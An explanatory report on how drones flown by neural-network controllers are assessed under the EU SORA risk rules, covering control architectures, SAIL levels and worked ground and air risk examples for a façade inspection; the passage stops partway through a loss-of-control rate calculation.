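# Certifying Learned Flight Controllers under Drone Operational Risk Assessment Rules

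## Learned flight controllers and the rules for flying drones

A learned flight controller is a function, usually a neural network, that turns a drone's measured state (its position, tilt, speed and rotation) into commands for its motors or control surfaces. It is trained on data or simulated flight, whereas a conventional controller uses equations that an engineer wrote and tuned.

Drone operators need permission from an aviation authority for all but the simplest flights. The authority mostly considers the operation, including how big and fast the drone is, who is underneath, and what else is in the air. People often call this process certification, though strictly only the riskiest operations need a certificate for the aircraft. For most of the others, the operator submits a risk assessment, and the standard European method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). In that assessment,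 a learned controller is one part of a larger argument that the operation is safe.

### The control loop and where learning enters

Most multirotor drones fly on a cascade of simple feedback controllers, each of which sets the target for the next. *Controller Diagrams*, part of the documentation for the widely used open-source autopilot PX4, describes a standard cascade. The outermost controller compares the drone's estimated position with its target position and commands a velocity in proportion to the error. A velocity controller turns this into an acceleration, which the software converts into a total thrust and a tilt. An attitude controller compares that tilt with the drone's current tilt and commands body rates, the speeds of rotation about the aircraft's three axes. The innermost controller calculates the torque needed to reach those rates, and an allocation step divides it among the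 motors. Every layer relies on an estimator, a form of Kalman filter, that combines the sensor readings.

For velocity and body rates PX4 uses PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control:

$$u = K_p\, e + K_i \int e\, dt + K_d \frac{de}{dt}$$

Here $e$ is the error, $u$ is the command, and the engineer tunes the three gains $K$. Position and attitude control need only the first term. PX4 also caps the commanded velocity, thrust and rotation rate, so an engineer can point to each limit and the line of arithmetic that enforces it.

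According to *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (2026), this cascade is still the default baseline for learned controllers. The study tuned the PID gains once and held them fixed in every wind condition to avoid giving the baseline knowledge of the wind. A cascade retuned for strong wind might have done better in the comparison.

A learned function can replace the entire cascade. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, trained a network with only 2084 parameters that maps position, orientation, velocity and rotation rate to motor commands. They flew it on ten quadrotors weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg. Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, built a module that runs networks on the flight computer's own microcontroller and keeps the rest of the autopilot intact.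 A network that goes straight from state to motors has no intermediate quantities, such as commanded tilt or body rate, for an engineer to read or cap.

Most neural controllers before RAPTOR replaced less of the conventional control system. Eschmann and colleagues describe them as outputting a total thrust and a set of body rates, which a conventional controller then converts into motor commands. They also discuss a design in which a conventional controller supplies the thrust and body rates, and the network learns only the conversion to motor commands.

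Designers can also keep the conventional controller and let a learned one correct it, within any limits they set. *Cascaded TD3-PID Hybrid Controller for Quadrotor Trajectory Tracking in Wind Disturbance Environments* (2026) describes a controller of this kind, which combines a PID cascade with TD3, a trial-and-error learning algorithm.

Finally, the network may handle perception rather than control, for instance by locating obstacles in a camera image. In *Machine Learning Applications in Unmanned Aviation*, Schopferer, Donkels and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center call perception the key application of machine learning in drones and list adaptive flight control among the other applications. Some systems combine perception and control. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) covers "end-to-end" systems that turn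 raw sensor data into flight commands, including a learned racing system that used onboard vision and inertial sensors to beat world-champion human pilots.

### How training works, and what changes afterwards

In reinforcement learning, the network flies the aircraft, nearly always in simulation at first, and a program scores the result. The designer writes the scoring rule, called the reward function, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to raise the expected total score. Eschmann and colleagues used a bonus for staying in the air and a penalty for ending the flight early. Each of their training runs lasted a million simulated steps and took about 31 minutes on one core of a laptop. The networks learned the main flying skills in the first 100,000 steps, and much of the remaining training improved their recovery from difficult starts, such as large tilts and high speeds. The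 method's known weakness is overfitting, in which a network that flies one simulated aircraft well can fail on a real one that differs slightly. Designers counter this by varying the simulated aircraft during training, but a network that has no information about which aircraft it is flying must then fly all of them cautiously.

In imitation learning, a teacher provides the target command for each state, and training reduces the difference between that command and the one produced by the student network. The teacher may be a human pilot, a conventional controller or another network. The method needs no reward function, but the student inherits the teacher's faults, and its own small errors can lead it into states not covered by its training examples. RAPTOR combines imitation learning with reinforcement learning. Eschmann and colleagues sampled 1000 simulated quadrotors, trained a separate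 teacher on each by reinforcement learning, and then trained one student to imitate all 1000. The student is not given the aircraft's properties, so it has to infer the relevant ones, such as the ratio of thrust to weight, from how the aircraft responds to its last few commands. It does this using a recurrent layer, a short-term memory that carries information from one step to the next.

A frozen controller keeps the same parameters after release, while an adaptive controller changes its parameters or internal estimates during or between flights. RAPTOR fits both descriptions because its parameters stay fixed but its memory changes. Neural-Fly, which the *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* review cites for stable, aggressive flight in winds above 12 m/s, is designed to adapt online.

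The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. Learned AI doesn't change in operation, so a designer can put each version through safety checks before release. Learning AI keeps changing in service, so it is impossible to qualify every version, and the FAA treats how to assure its safety as a research topic. RAPTOR looks like learned AI under this scheme, since a tester could check the exact parameter file that will fly. The tester would need to examine how the memory behaves over time and on different aircraft, as well as how the network responds to single inputs.

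Keeping the network frozen depends as much on discipline as on software. In the PX4 version, the parameters are stored on a memory card, and according to PX4's *RAPTOR* documentation, a user can upload a new network without reinstalling the autopilot. The aircraft and its firmware would then look the same even though the controller had changed.

### Three categories of operation

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) divides drone flights into open, specific and certified categories. Flights in the open category need no prior authorisation, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kg, stay in the pilot's sight (with a few exceptions) and within 120 metres of the ground, keep a safe distance from people, carry no dangerous goods and drop nothing.

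An operator who cannot meet one of those conditions moves into the specific category. Operators in this category usually carry out a risk assessment, propose measures to reduce the risks and apply for an operational authorisation. They can skip the application if the flight matches a standard scenario, which requires only a declaration, or if they hold a certificate that lets them approve their own operations.

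The certified category covers flights that pass over crowds, carry people, or carry dangerous goods that could seriously harm bystanders in an accident. An authority can also place an operation in this category if it concludes that the risk can't be controlled without certification. Both the aircraft and the operator need certificates in this category, and the pilot may need a licence.

None of these conditions depends on how the flight controller was developed, so using a neural network rather than a conventional controller does not by itself change an operation's category.

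SORA is the usual risk assessment for the specific category. It comes from the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of aviation authorities that drafts common recommendations. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) is version 2.5 of the method. The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted SORA for Europe in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). As an acceptable means of compliance, SORA can be used to meet the regulation's requirement for a risk assessment, but the regulation does not prescribe it.

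Responsibility is split four ways. The designer produces the evidence about how the aircraft works. The operator assembles the case, applies for the authorisation and answers for safe flying afterwards. The national authority judges the case, issues the authorisation and supervises the operator. EASA verifies designs, though how often it gets involved depends on the SAIL, a level from I to VI that rises with the risk on the ground and in the air. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) gives the division:

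| SAIL | What the design side needs |
|---|---|
| I to III | Mostly declarations based on the designer's evidence, which the national authority may collect from the operator |
| IV | A design verification report from EASA |
| V and VI | A type certificate, the kind of approval that crewed aircraft need |

Whatever the SAIL, EASA must also issue a report when the operator claims the highest level for containment (keeping the drone inside its assigned area) or for technical means of softening a ground impact.

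The first row matters most for learned control. Up to SAIL III, a neural controller can enter service on its designer's statement that the aircraft meets the requirements, without EASA having looked at it. The national authority can still ask for the evidence, but the operator may be unable to provide it. EASA notes that the designer holds evidence about the design that no one else has and may choose whether to share it. An operator who has bought a drone with a learned controller will rarely have the training records.

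### The safety targets

SORA derives its requirements from limits on how often bystanders may be harmed. For people on the ground, EASA sets the target at fewer than one death per million flight hours. For mid-air collisions, the limit is one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mainly see and avoid each other, which mostly means uncontrolled airspace, and one per billion where air traffic control mainly keeps aircraft apart. EASA chose all three figures so that drones would pose no greater risk to people outside the operation than crewed aviation does.

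The ground target does not translate directly into a permitted failure rate for the controller. Roughly,

$$\text{deaths per flight hour} = \text{losses of control per flight hour} \times \text{deaths per loss of control}$$

Suppose one in every hundred losses of control over a district would kill someone. To stay under one death per million flight hours, a drone would have to lose control less than once per 10,000 hours there. Over empty fields, the same drone could lose control far more often and still meet the target.

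In this calculation, EASA applies the term "loss of control" to any situation whose outcome "highly relies on providence" or that no contingency procedure can handle. Examples include a drone leaving its route and crashing while the pilot is unable to control it, and an unplanned termination of the flight, even inside the intended airspace. A learned controller that wobbles badly in a gust and then settles has not caused a loss of control, provided that nobody was in immediate danger and the crew could still manage the flight.

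Estimating the rate is the hard part. Schopferer and colleagues write in *Machine Learning Applications in Unmanned Aviation* that established aviation risk analysis relies heavily on statistical failure rates, and that there is no settled way to obtain them for machine-learned components. They think SORA may still help because it already limits a drone to stated conditions, and a learned component needs similar limits.

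### Two meanings of robustness

Drone regulators and control engineers both use the word "robustness", for quite different things.

| | SORA robustness | Control robustness |
|---|---|---|
| What has it | A safety measure or safety objective | A controller |
| What it means | The lower of two ratings: integrity (how well the measure reduces risk) and assurance (how surely that is known) | The ability to keep the aircraft stable and on course despite disturbances, sensor errors and model errors |
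| How people express it | Low, medium or high | Usually as a margin, such as the strongest wind the aircraft can withstand |

Assurance depends largely on who has seen the evidence. At the low level, EASA accepts the applicant's declaration. At the medium level, the declaration should refer to the evidence, and the applicant normally submits that evidence too, unless they have followed a method that EASA has published. At the high level, the authority or a body it designates verifies the result. A measure's SORA robustness is the lower of its integrity and assurance ratings, so a measure with medium integrity and low assurance has low robustness.

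Eschmann and colleagues tested RAPTOR's control robustness by flying it in wind, hitting the aircraft with a tool in flight, mixing different propellers and trying a quadrotor with more than twice the highest thrust-to-weight ratio in training. An operator could cite such results in support of integrity, but if the operator only declared them, SORA robustness would stay low however well the drone flew. Conversely, a parachute can receive a high rating for softening the impact without improving the controller.

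### Automatic and autonomous drones

EASA's *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020) describes an autonomous drone as one that flies safely without a pilot's intervention and uses artificial intelligence to cope with unforeseen emergencies. An automatic drone follows a route the operator defined beforehand, and the pilot takes over when something unexpected happens. EASA allows automatic drones in every category but bars autonomous ones from the open category, because they need more verification than that category provides for.

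Whether a drone operation is legally autonomous depends on whether the pilot can intervene, not on whether the drone has a neural network on board. The European Commission's regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the drone flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". Guidance from the British regulator, UK CAA's *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*, adds that a pre-programmed return home after a lost radio link does not make an operation autonomous. The SORA glossary, JARUS's *Annex I* (2024), similarly defines an autonomous aircraft as one that does not allow the pilot to intervene in managing the flight. Neither definition mentions AI, so a drone running only PID loops would be autonomous if its pilot had no way to intervene.

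RAPTOR shows how a drone can use a learned inner loop without being autonomous. PX4's developers recommend testing it with a spring-loaded switch. The pilot takes off in a conventional mode, then holds the switch to hand control to the network. The network computes every motor command while the switch is held, but the pilot can return to the conventional mode at any moment by letting go. Even under EASA's 2020 description, a drone that used this network to follow a fixed route would be automatic, because the network controls how the drone holds the route but not where it goes.

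The pilot must be able to use the switch to change the course of the flight. This requires a working switch, a reliable link and a conventional mode that can recover the aircraft from whatever state the network has left it in. The network issues commands hundreds of times a second, and if it flipped the aircraft close to the ground, no pilot would react in time. That is a serious safety problem, but it has little to do with autonomy, because no pilot can correct a faulty PID rate loop in time either, and ordinary quadrotors are still not considered autonomous.

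JARUS also grades automation by level instead of treating it as simply present or absent. *JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations* (Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues, 2023) assesses automation function by function and describes the roles of manufacturer, operator, pilot, service provider and regulator at each level. Assessing each function separately suits learned control well, because software has long stabilised multirotors, and replacing its equations with a neural network does not change the division of work between pilot and machine.

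EASA's newer work on AI also grades systems by the human's part in the operation, from assistance (Level 1) through human-AI teaming (Level 2) to "advanced automation" (Level 3), where the human may be remote or absent. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the agency's first proposal for AI rules covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. EASA (2026) covers reinforcement learning in a draft concept paper, which was open for comment until August 12, 2026. RAPTOR used both supervised and reinforcement learning, since its final network was trained to imitate teachers that had learned by reinforcement, and imitation is a form of supervised learning.

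## How ground and air risk decide how much evidence is needed

A building contractor wants close photographs of a façade on a fenced city site. The drone is a quadrotor that measures 0.9 m from blade tip to blade tip, weighs a few kilograms and can reach 20 m/s. A frozen neural network flies it at up to 40 m above the ground. SORA assigns this operation an assurance level, called a SAIL, which determines whether EASA has to examine the design.

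In Steps 1 to 9 of the method, the operator works out what has to be proved, and in Step 10 the operator collects the proof. EASA advises operators to have the national authority confirm the outcome of the first nine steps before starting the tenth, which makes sense when the evidence is expensive. Two versions of the flight show how much depends on the site. In Case A, the fence encloses all the ground on which the drone might come down. In Case B, the site is smaller, and the drone might come down on a busy street.

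### The ground under the flight

Step 2 starts with geometry. The operator marks out the flight geography, where the drone flies normally, and adds a contingency volume around it, where the crew brings a straying drone back or lands it. Together they form the operational volume. The ground risk buffer surrounds it, and EASA's simplest rule makes the buffer as wide as the volume is high, plus half the width of the drone:

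$$S_{\text{buffer}} = H + \tfrac{1}{2}D = 40 + 0.45 \approx 40\ \text{m}$$

The height $H$ is measured to the top of the contingency volume, so the planned flight has to stay lower. At an inspection speed of 5 m/s, EASA's sample formulas allow 1 m for altimeter error, 3.5 m for a pilot reaction time of one second, and 1.3 m for the height the drone gains as it loses speed. If the top of the contingency volume is at 40 m, the planned flight should stay below about 34 m.

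The same formulas give a contingency volume about 13 m wide. Of this, 3 m allows for position-holding error, one of the few inputs that depend on the quality of the controller. An operator with evidence that a learned controller holds position more tightly can use a smaller figure, but this narrows the volume by at most 3 m. A controller that drifts further in gusts needs a wider volume.

Adding the buffer, the fence in Case A has to stand about 54 m from the edge of the flight geography, and many city sites are too small for that. For multirotors, EASA also allows a ballistic calculation, if the authority accepts it. This treats the drone as a thrown object whose motors have stopped:

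$$S_{\text{buffer}} = V\sqrt{\frac{2H}{g}} + \tfrac{1}{2}D$$

For a drone flying at 5 m/s and a height of 40 m, the buffer shrinks to about 15 m and the total to 28 m. A site that is in Case B under the simple rule could therefore be in Case A under the ballistic rule. Where the fence limits the space, EASA recommends working inwards from the fence to find the largest flight geography that fits.

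Both results assume that the drone leaves the volume at roughly its inspection speed, which is reasonable for a motor failure but less so for a misbehaving controller. If a network drove the drone out of the volume at its full speed of 20 m/s and the motors then stopped, the ballistic formula would put the crash about 58 m away, beyond even the 40 m buffer. The simple rule covers the ballistic distance only at speeds up to about 14 m/s. Air resistance would reduce this distance somewhat, but a designer relying on the smaller buffer should be able to explain what would stop the drone from accelerating.

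### The intrinsic ground risk class

The operator next looks up the intrinsic ground risk class (GRC), which is the class before any credit for safety measures, in a table of drone size, speed and population density. The drone must be within both the size and speed limits of its column.

| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s | Up to 20 m and 120 m/s | Up to 40 m and 200 m/s |
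|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground area | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA | Outside SORA | Outside SORA |

The example drone belongs in the first column. Speed here means the highest airspeed that can be commanded, as the designer defines it, so flying a particular mission slowly does not change the column. If a network replaces the whole PID cascade, the cascade's velocity cap is lost and the designer has to limit speed another way, for example by restricting the targets given to the network. If the drone could exceed 25 m/s, it would move to the second column and Case B would start one class higher.

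In Case A, the fence encloses a controlled ground area, so the ground risk class is 1. The operator alone is responsible for keeping uninvolved people out, and the authority may ask how the operator does this. Construction workers do not count as involved persons merely because they are on site.

In Case B the class is 6. The highest density under the operational volume or buffer sets the class for the whole flight, so a buffer that covers part of one pavement is treated as if all of it lay over the street. EASA describes the band up to 50,000 people per km² as high-density metropolitan, with mostly large multistorey buildings. For low flights, it suggests population maps with squares of 200 m by 200 m. Such a square is larger than many building sites, so its density reflects the neighbourhood more than the street itself. Operators can use better data, such as their own site inspections,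 if the authority accepts it.

Each step down the table's populated rows means about ten times as many people per square kilometre, and each step to the right usually means about ten times as much ground on which a crash could hit someone. EASA assumes 6.5 m² for a 1 m drone and 65 m² for a 3 m drone. However, a single drone of up to 250 g that flies no faster than 25 m/s scores 1 at any density, except over crowds. RAPTOR, with identical parameters, could therefore score 1 on its 32 g quadrotor and 6 on its 2.4 kg one over the same street.

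### Credit for reducing the ground risk

Without any credit, Case B stays at GRC 6, which leads to SAIL V and a type certificate. Step 3 lets the operator subtract points for four kinds of measure, depending on the SORA robustness of each:

| Measure | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheltering: buildings protect most people | −1 | −2 | Not available |
| Operational restrictions: flying where and when fewer people are present | None | −1 | −2 |
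| Ground observation: the crew sees people and steers away | −1 | Not available | Not available |
| Reduced impact: a parachute, for example | None | −1 | −2 |

To get the first point for sheltering, the operator only has to declare that the drone weighs less than 25 kg, that it will fly over an area of buildings where the vast majority of people are normally indoors, and that it will avoid large outdoor crowds. EASA expects a drone of that weight not to break through an ordinary building, though tents and glass roofs are exceptions. It gives the credit because research shows that people spend at most about 10% of their time outdoors. The example drone qualifies, so Case B drops to GRC 5.

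That credit is less convincing for a buffer that lies mostly over a street. Suppose the buffer covers 80 m of a street 15 m wide. At the top of the density band, that area would hold 60 people, with about 6 outdoors under the assumption behind the credit. A busy pavement at lunchtime could easily hold 20. EASA intends the credit to reflect an average over time, not a particular hour, and expects it to hold in most towns despite some unsheltered areas. The operator can therefore probably claim the point, but an authority may adjust the assumed proportion if it has better evidence.

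To earn a second point for sheltering, the operator must also restrict the hours of flight and have evidence that an even larger share of people are indoors during those hours. EASA gives night flights as an example, which would suit a thermal survey better than ordinary photography. The second point lowers Case B to GRC 4. The operator cannot combine this higher credit with the one for operational restrictions, because both would count the same quiet hours.

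The operator could also reach GRC 4 by combining the basic sheltering credit with a medium-robustness operational restriction, such as flying early on Sunday mornings. This would require evidence that about 90% fewer people are present then than Step 2 assumed, and the authority would have to accept the data. Closing the pavement during flights might work even better, because the street would become part of the controlled ground area and the flight would return to Case A.

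Ground observation could also supply the second point, and the operator need only document the procedure and declare that it works. Earlier versions of SORA lowered the intrinsic class for flights within the pilot's sight, but in version 2.5 JARUS removed this reduction from the table and moved it to the mitigations. Ground observation fits Case B poorly because the crew has to watch most of the ground below and steer the drone away from people, whereas the drone has to stay by the façade and is not meant to cross the street at all. The measure also assumes that the drone goes where the pilot steers it, which a faulty controller might prevent.

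A parachute is the usual way to reduce the impact. For medium robustness, it must cut the risk to people by about 90%, and no single failure may both cause the loss of control and impair the parachute. A trigger that runs on the same computer as the neural network would need close examination on this point. Drones of at most 900 g and 19 m/s have a simpler way to meet the technical assurance requirement, but the example drone is 1 m/s too fast. A parachute can enlarge the required buffer, because a drone that sinks at 4 m/s from 40 m in an 8 m/s wind drifts 80 m before it lands.

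Credits for sheltering, restrictions or observation cannot lower a drone's score below the score for a controlled ground area, because there is nobody to protect in such an area.

### Air risk above a building site

Step 4 estimates how often the drone would meet a crewed aircraft. The initial air risk class (ARC) depends on the height, whether air traffic control manages the airspace, how close the nearest airport or heliport is, and whether the ground below is urban or rural. Low, uncontrolled airspace normally starts at ARC-c over a city and ARC-b over countryside. EASA treats the air above a town as busier, all the way down to the ground, because aerial work, deliveries and emergency flights are more likely there. The authority can raise the class if local traffic is heavier than assumed in the general scheme.

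Flying close to a building can lower the air risk class to ARC-a. EASA uses this class for "atypical" airspace, where crewed aircraft are so rare that the drone needs no system for avoiding them. Its examples include reserved airspace and very low flights close to obstacles, in areas where crewed aircraft generally do not operate. A façade inspection fits the second description well, because a helicopter pilot will not normally fly within metres of a wall. The authority still has to accept this argument. EASA also excludes places where a crewed aircraft might land, so a hospital helipad on the next roof would probably rule out ARC-a.

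If the authority does not accept ARC-a, the operator can apply strategic mitigations in Step 5. The CAA's *Annex C*, the British guidance on this step, defines these as measures taken before take-off to control which types of crewed aircraft the drone encounters, how often it encounters them or how long it is exposed to them. For example, an operator could fly only at certain hours or within certain boundaries. The rules and structure of the airspace can also lower the ARC, though the authority controls those.

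The simplest way to lower the air risk class at a building site is to keep the drone in sight. EASA assumes that the crew can then see other aircraft coming, so it allows flights within visual line of sight to drop by one class, but never to ARC-a. The same reduction can apply when the pilot cannot see the drone but is in contact with airspace observers. In the example, keeping the drone within visual line of sight lowers the flight from ARC-c to ARC-b.

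EASA's sample formula gives about 314 m as the farthest distance at which a pilot can make out the position and orientation of a 0.9 m multirotor. Flights on a building site are unlikely to exceed that distance, but the building may block the pilot's view. If the pilot loses sight of the drone when it goes round a corner, the operator needs an observer on the other side or has to treat that part of the flight as beyond visual line of sight.

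The air risk class (ARC) covers only some of the things that could go wrong in the air. JARUS's *Anexo C Evaluacion del riesgo de colision de mitigacion estrategica* (2024) excludes encounters between drones, bad weather, lost radio links, automatic responses and controlled flight into terrain. The risk that a learned controller will drift into a façade in a gust therefore doesn't affect the ARC. The danger from falling wreckage counts as ground risk instead.

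### Avoiding other aircraft

Step 6 addresses the remaining collision risk through tactical mitigations, which are applied during the flight. JARUS's *Anexo D Evaluacion del riesgo de colision de mitigaciones tacticas* (2024) accepts visual line of sight, where the pilot can see the drone and the surrounding sky, as generally sufficient for low, medium and high requirements, though an authority may ask for more. The operator documents how the pilot will spot traffic and when the drone will give way.

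Beyond visual line of sight, the required performance depends on the ARC that remains after Step 5. The Polish aviation authority's forms for operators, ULC's *TMPR ARC b* and ULC's *TMPR ARC c*, give approximate detection rates for the two middle classes:

| Remaining ARC | Chance of meeting crewed aircraft | Requirement beyond visual line of sight | Share of aircraft to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
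| a | Extremely low | None | None |
| b | Low but not negligible | Low | About 50% |
| c | Moderate | Medium | About 90% |
| d | High | High | Set by recognised technical standards |

The requirement covers five functions, and a learned flight controller affects them unequally. For detection, the operator may use ground radar, a receiver for the signals that aircraft broadcast, or a traffic service, none of which involves the flight controller. For the decision function, a pilot or a separate program chooses whether and how to give way. For command, the crew or the program sends the instruction to the drone, and this step depends mainly on the radio link and its delay.

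Execution is the function that depends directly on the controller, because the drone has to perform the manoeuvre. At low level in ARC-b, EASA expects the manoeuvre to be mostly a rapid descent to a height where no crewed aircraft should be. A network trained mainly to hover and follow gentle paths may have had little training on rapid descents, so a designer should test them specifically, including next to a wall. The last function, feedback, lets the crew or system check that the manoeuvre is working and correct it. It depends partly on the controller, since a correction helps only if the drone responds predictably.

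The standards body ASTM (2023) sets safety thresholds for detect-and-avoid systems without prescribing a design, so a neural network that finds aircraft in camera images could in principle meet them. The standard covers only the avoidance of crewed aircraft. A network that keeps the drone off scaffolding does not count towards this requirement, even though it may be the most useful safety feature on a building site.

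### From two scores to a SAIL

Step 7 combines the final GRC with the remaining ARC:

| Final GRC | ARC-a | ARC-b | ARC-c | ARC-d | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | I | II | IV | VI | Case A |
| 3 | II | II | IV | VI | |
| 4 | III | III | IV | VI | Case B, credit of 2 |
| 5 | IV | IV | IV | VI | Case B, credit of 1 |
| 6 | V | V | V | VI | Case B, no credit |
| 7 | VI | VI | VI | VI | |

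Any operation with a GRC above 7 belongs in the certified category.

For the same drone flying over the street, each point of credit changes who examines the neural network. With no credit the aircraft needs a type certificate, with one point it needs a design verification report (DVR), and with two points the authority may accept the designer's own statement, as long as the ARC is a or b.

In ARC-c, the result is SAIL IV for every GRC up to 5. In Case A, if the pilot keeps the drone in sight, the flight is in ARC-b and needs only SAIL II. If the drone flies out of sight behind the building, with no observer and no other reduction, the flight remains in ARC-c and needs SAIL IV, even though everyone below is involved in the operation. The operator would then need a drone with an EASA report because of the air risk alone, which costs much more than posting an observer.

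A rough calculation shows what SAIL IV is meant to achieve. EASA associates it with fewer than one loss of control per 10,000 flight hours. At 50,000 people per km², the 6.5 m² that a crash of this drone could affect contains 0.33 people on average, or 0.033 if nine in ten are indoors. If every impact killed, the result would be

$$10^{-4} \times 0.033 \approx 3 \times 10^{-6}\ \text{deaths per flight hour}$$

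This is about three times the target of one death per million hours. At 15,000 people per km², still in the same band, the drone would meet the target. The bands are too broad for a more precise result, and the calculation also assumes every crash happens over the street, although the drone would spend most of its time over the site. For a learned controller, the important input is the loss-of-control rate, which SORA does not derive from anything about the controller. The SAIL sets the rate that the operation should achieve, and the evidence then has to make that rate believable.

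### Containment and the safety objectives

In Step 8, the operator considers what happens if the drone flies away. The operator examines the area as far out as the drone could fly in three minutes at full speed, with a minimum of 5 km. The example drone would cover 3.6 km, so the 5 km minimum applies.

For a drone this small, low containment is enough at every SAIL if the surrounding area averages under 50,000 people per km² and no outdoor gathering within 1 km exceeds 40,000 people. A larger gathering can raise the requirement, starting with the lowest SAILs, because a low SAIL offers less assurance against losing control and the design has to do more to stop a runaway drone. With 100,000 people at a nearby festival, the fenced flight in Case A would need medium containment at SAIL I or II, while the flight beside the street would still need only low containment at SAIL IV. Each containment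 level has its own design criteria.

Step 9 sets the required robustness for each of the 17 operational safety objectives (OSOs). Many concern the crew, procedures and maintenance. These four bear most directly on the design of a flight controller:

| Objective | SAIL I and II | SAIL III | SAIL IV | SAIL V and VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential components follow an airworthiness design standard (OSO 4) | Not required | Not required | Medium | High |
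| The design considers system safety and reliability (OSO 5) | Not required | Low | Medium | High |
| The drone automatically protects its flight limits from human error (OSO 18) | Not required | Low | Medium | High |
| The drone can cope with adverse environmental conditions (OSO 24) | Not required | Medium | High | High |

"Not required" means that the operator need not show compliance to the authority, though EASA encourages applicants to consider the objective anyway. In Case A, flown within sight, the operator could obtain an authorisation without submitting any evidence of how reliable the network is or how it behaves in wind. That seems defensible if the fence, buffer and entry controls keep bystanders away. It is much less reassuring for the workers inside the fence, because SORA sets its targets for uninvolved people.

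### Who checks the design

The SAIL determines how closely anyone outside the design company looks at the aircraft, and also how closely the national authority looks at the operator:

| SAIL | Check on the design | Check on the operator |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | The national authority may accept the designer's statement | For flights within sight, the authority may review only a completed compliance checklist |
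| III | The national authority may accept the designer's statement | The operator submits its operations manual, and the authority or a body it designates audits the organisation before the first flight |
| IV | EASA issues a design verification report | The operator holds an operator certificate or an equivalent approval, and the authority or its designated body verifies its competence |
| V and VI | EASA issues a type certificate | As for SAIL IV |

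The required evidence increases most between SAIL III and SAIL IV. At SAIL III, the authority's staff may never learn that a neural network flies the drone. A single point of sheltering credit can determine which of the two levels applies to the drone in Case B, and the operator earns that point with evidence about pedestrians.

### No question about learned control

The two scores depend only on the drone's size and speed, the people below, the airspace, and the measures that protect them. Replacing the neural network with a PID cascade would not change any number in the example, as long as the drone kept the same speed and held its position equally well. EASA's application form also has no field for the control software, although EASA asks for the type of propulsion, the type of radio link and whether the drone has a green flashing light.

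There is a good argument for scoring learned and conventional controllers the same way. The scores measure how much harm a loss of control could do, and a falling drone is equally dangerous whichever kind of controller failed. The kind of controller affects how likely a loss of control is, which the safety objectives address. A separate penalty for learned control would also apply to a network that flies better than the controller it replaced.

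The scores are not fully independent of the controller, which is a weakness. The buffer is based on a plausible exit speed, ground observation depends on the drone obeying the pilot, and collision avoidance depends on it being able to descend quickly on command. A learned controller could undermine all of these at once, and at SAIL I and II the operator does not have to show the authority that the system is reliable. EASA makes one allowance for unfamiliar technology at SAIL II, where it adds guidance under OSO 5 on designs with novel or complex features "for which very limited operational experience is available". A neural flight controller would often fit that description, but EASA does not mention learning there, so the applicant or the authority has to recognise that the guidance applies.

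## Evidence from design documents and the training process

The documents SORA requires for a flight controller range from none at SAIL I to a full certification file at SAIL V. Most fall under two safety objectives. OSO 4 covers the design standard for essential components. EASA's *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) defines these as components whose failure would significantly impair the operator's ability to keep loss of control rare enough, which clearly includes a network that commands the motors. OSO 5 covers what happens when part of the aircraft, or an outside system it relies on, goes wrong. EASA does not mention machine learning under either objective, so a designer has to work out how a trained network fits requirements that EASA wrote with motors, sensors and ordinary software in mind.

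### What the designer has to write

| SAIL | OSO 4: design standard | OSO 5: safety and reliability |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nothing | Nothing |
| II | Nothing | A short written justification, but only for novel or complex features |
| III | Nothing | A functional hazard assessment and an appraisal of the design and installation |
| IV | An accepted airworthiness standard, with a target of one loss of control per 10,000 flight hours | Also a safety assessment to an accepted standard, and a strategy for detecting and managing failures |
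| V | The same, with a target of one per 100,000 hours | Also limits on how often serious failures occur, no single failure with catastrophic results, and an accepted method of developing software |
| VI | The same, with a target of one per million hours | As for SAIL V |

Either the designer or the authority can trigger the SAIL II justification by identifying a novel feature. The designer then has to explain, with functional diagrams, how the system works and how the design minimises hazards after a probable failure. Novelty depends on the designer's own operational experience, not the industry's, so a company that downloaded a network last month would have to provide the justification even if another company, having flown the same network for thousands of hours, could reasonably leave it out.

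At SAIL III, the designer considers how each of the aircraft's functions could go wrong and grades the consequences. The appraisal then covers how the parts fit together, for which EASA accepts a simple written explanation with diagrams. For a drone that uses the PX4 module of Hegre and colleagues, the diagram would show the network and the conventional controllers running on the same flight computer and relying on the same estimator. This would show that switching back to the conventional controllers would not help if the estimator were wrong.

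The design has to minimise hazards from any "probable" malfunction or failure, meaning one that the designer expects to occur at least once in a drone's life. In EASA's example of a numerical budget for SAIL III, technical faults may cause at most one loss of control per 10,000 flight hours. This figure relies on the traditional assumption that technical faults account for 10% of all losses of control, which is questionable for a drone whose software does nearly all the flying.

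Suppose the façade drone meets a severe gust once every five hours, and its network fails to recover from one such gust in a thousand:

$$0.2 \times 0.001 = 2 \times 10^{-4}\ \text{losses of control per flight hour}$$

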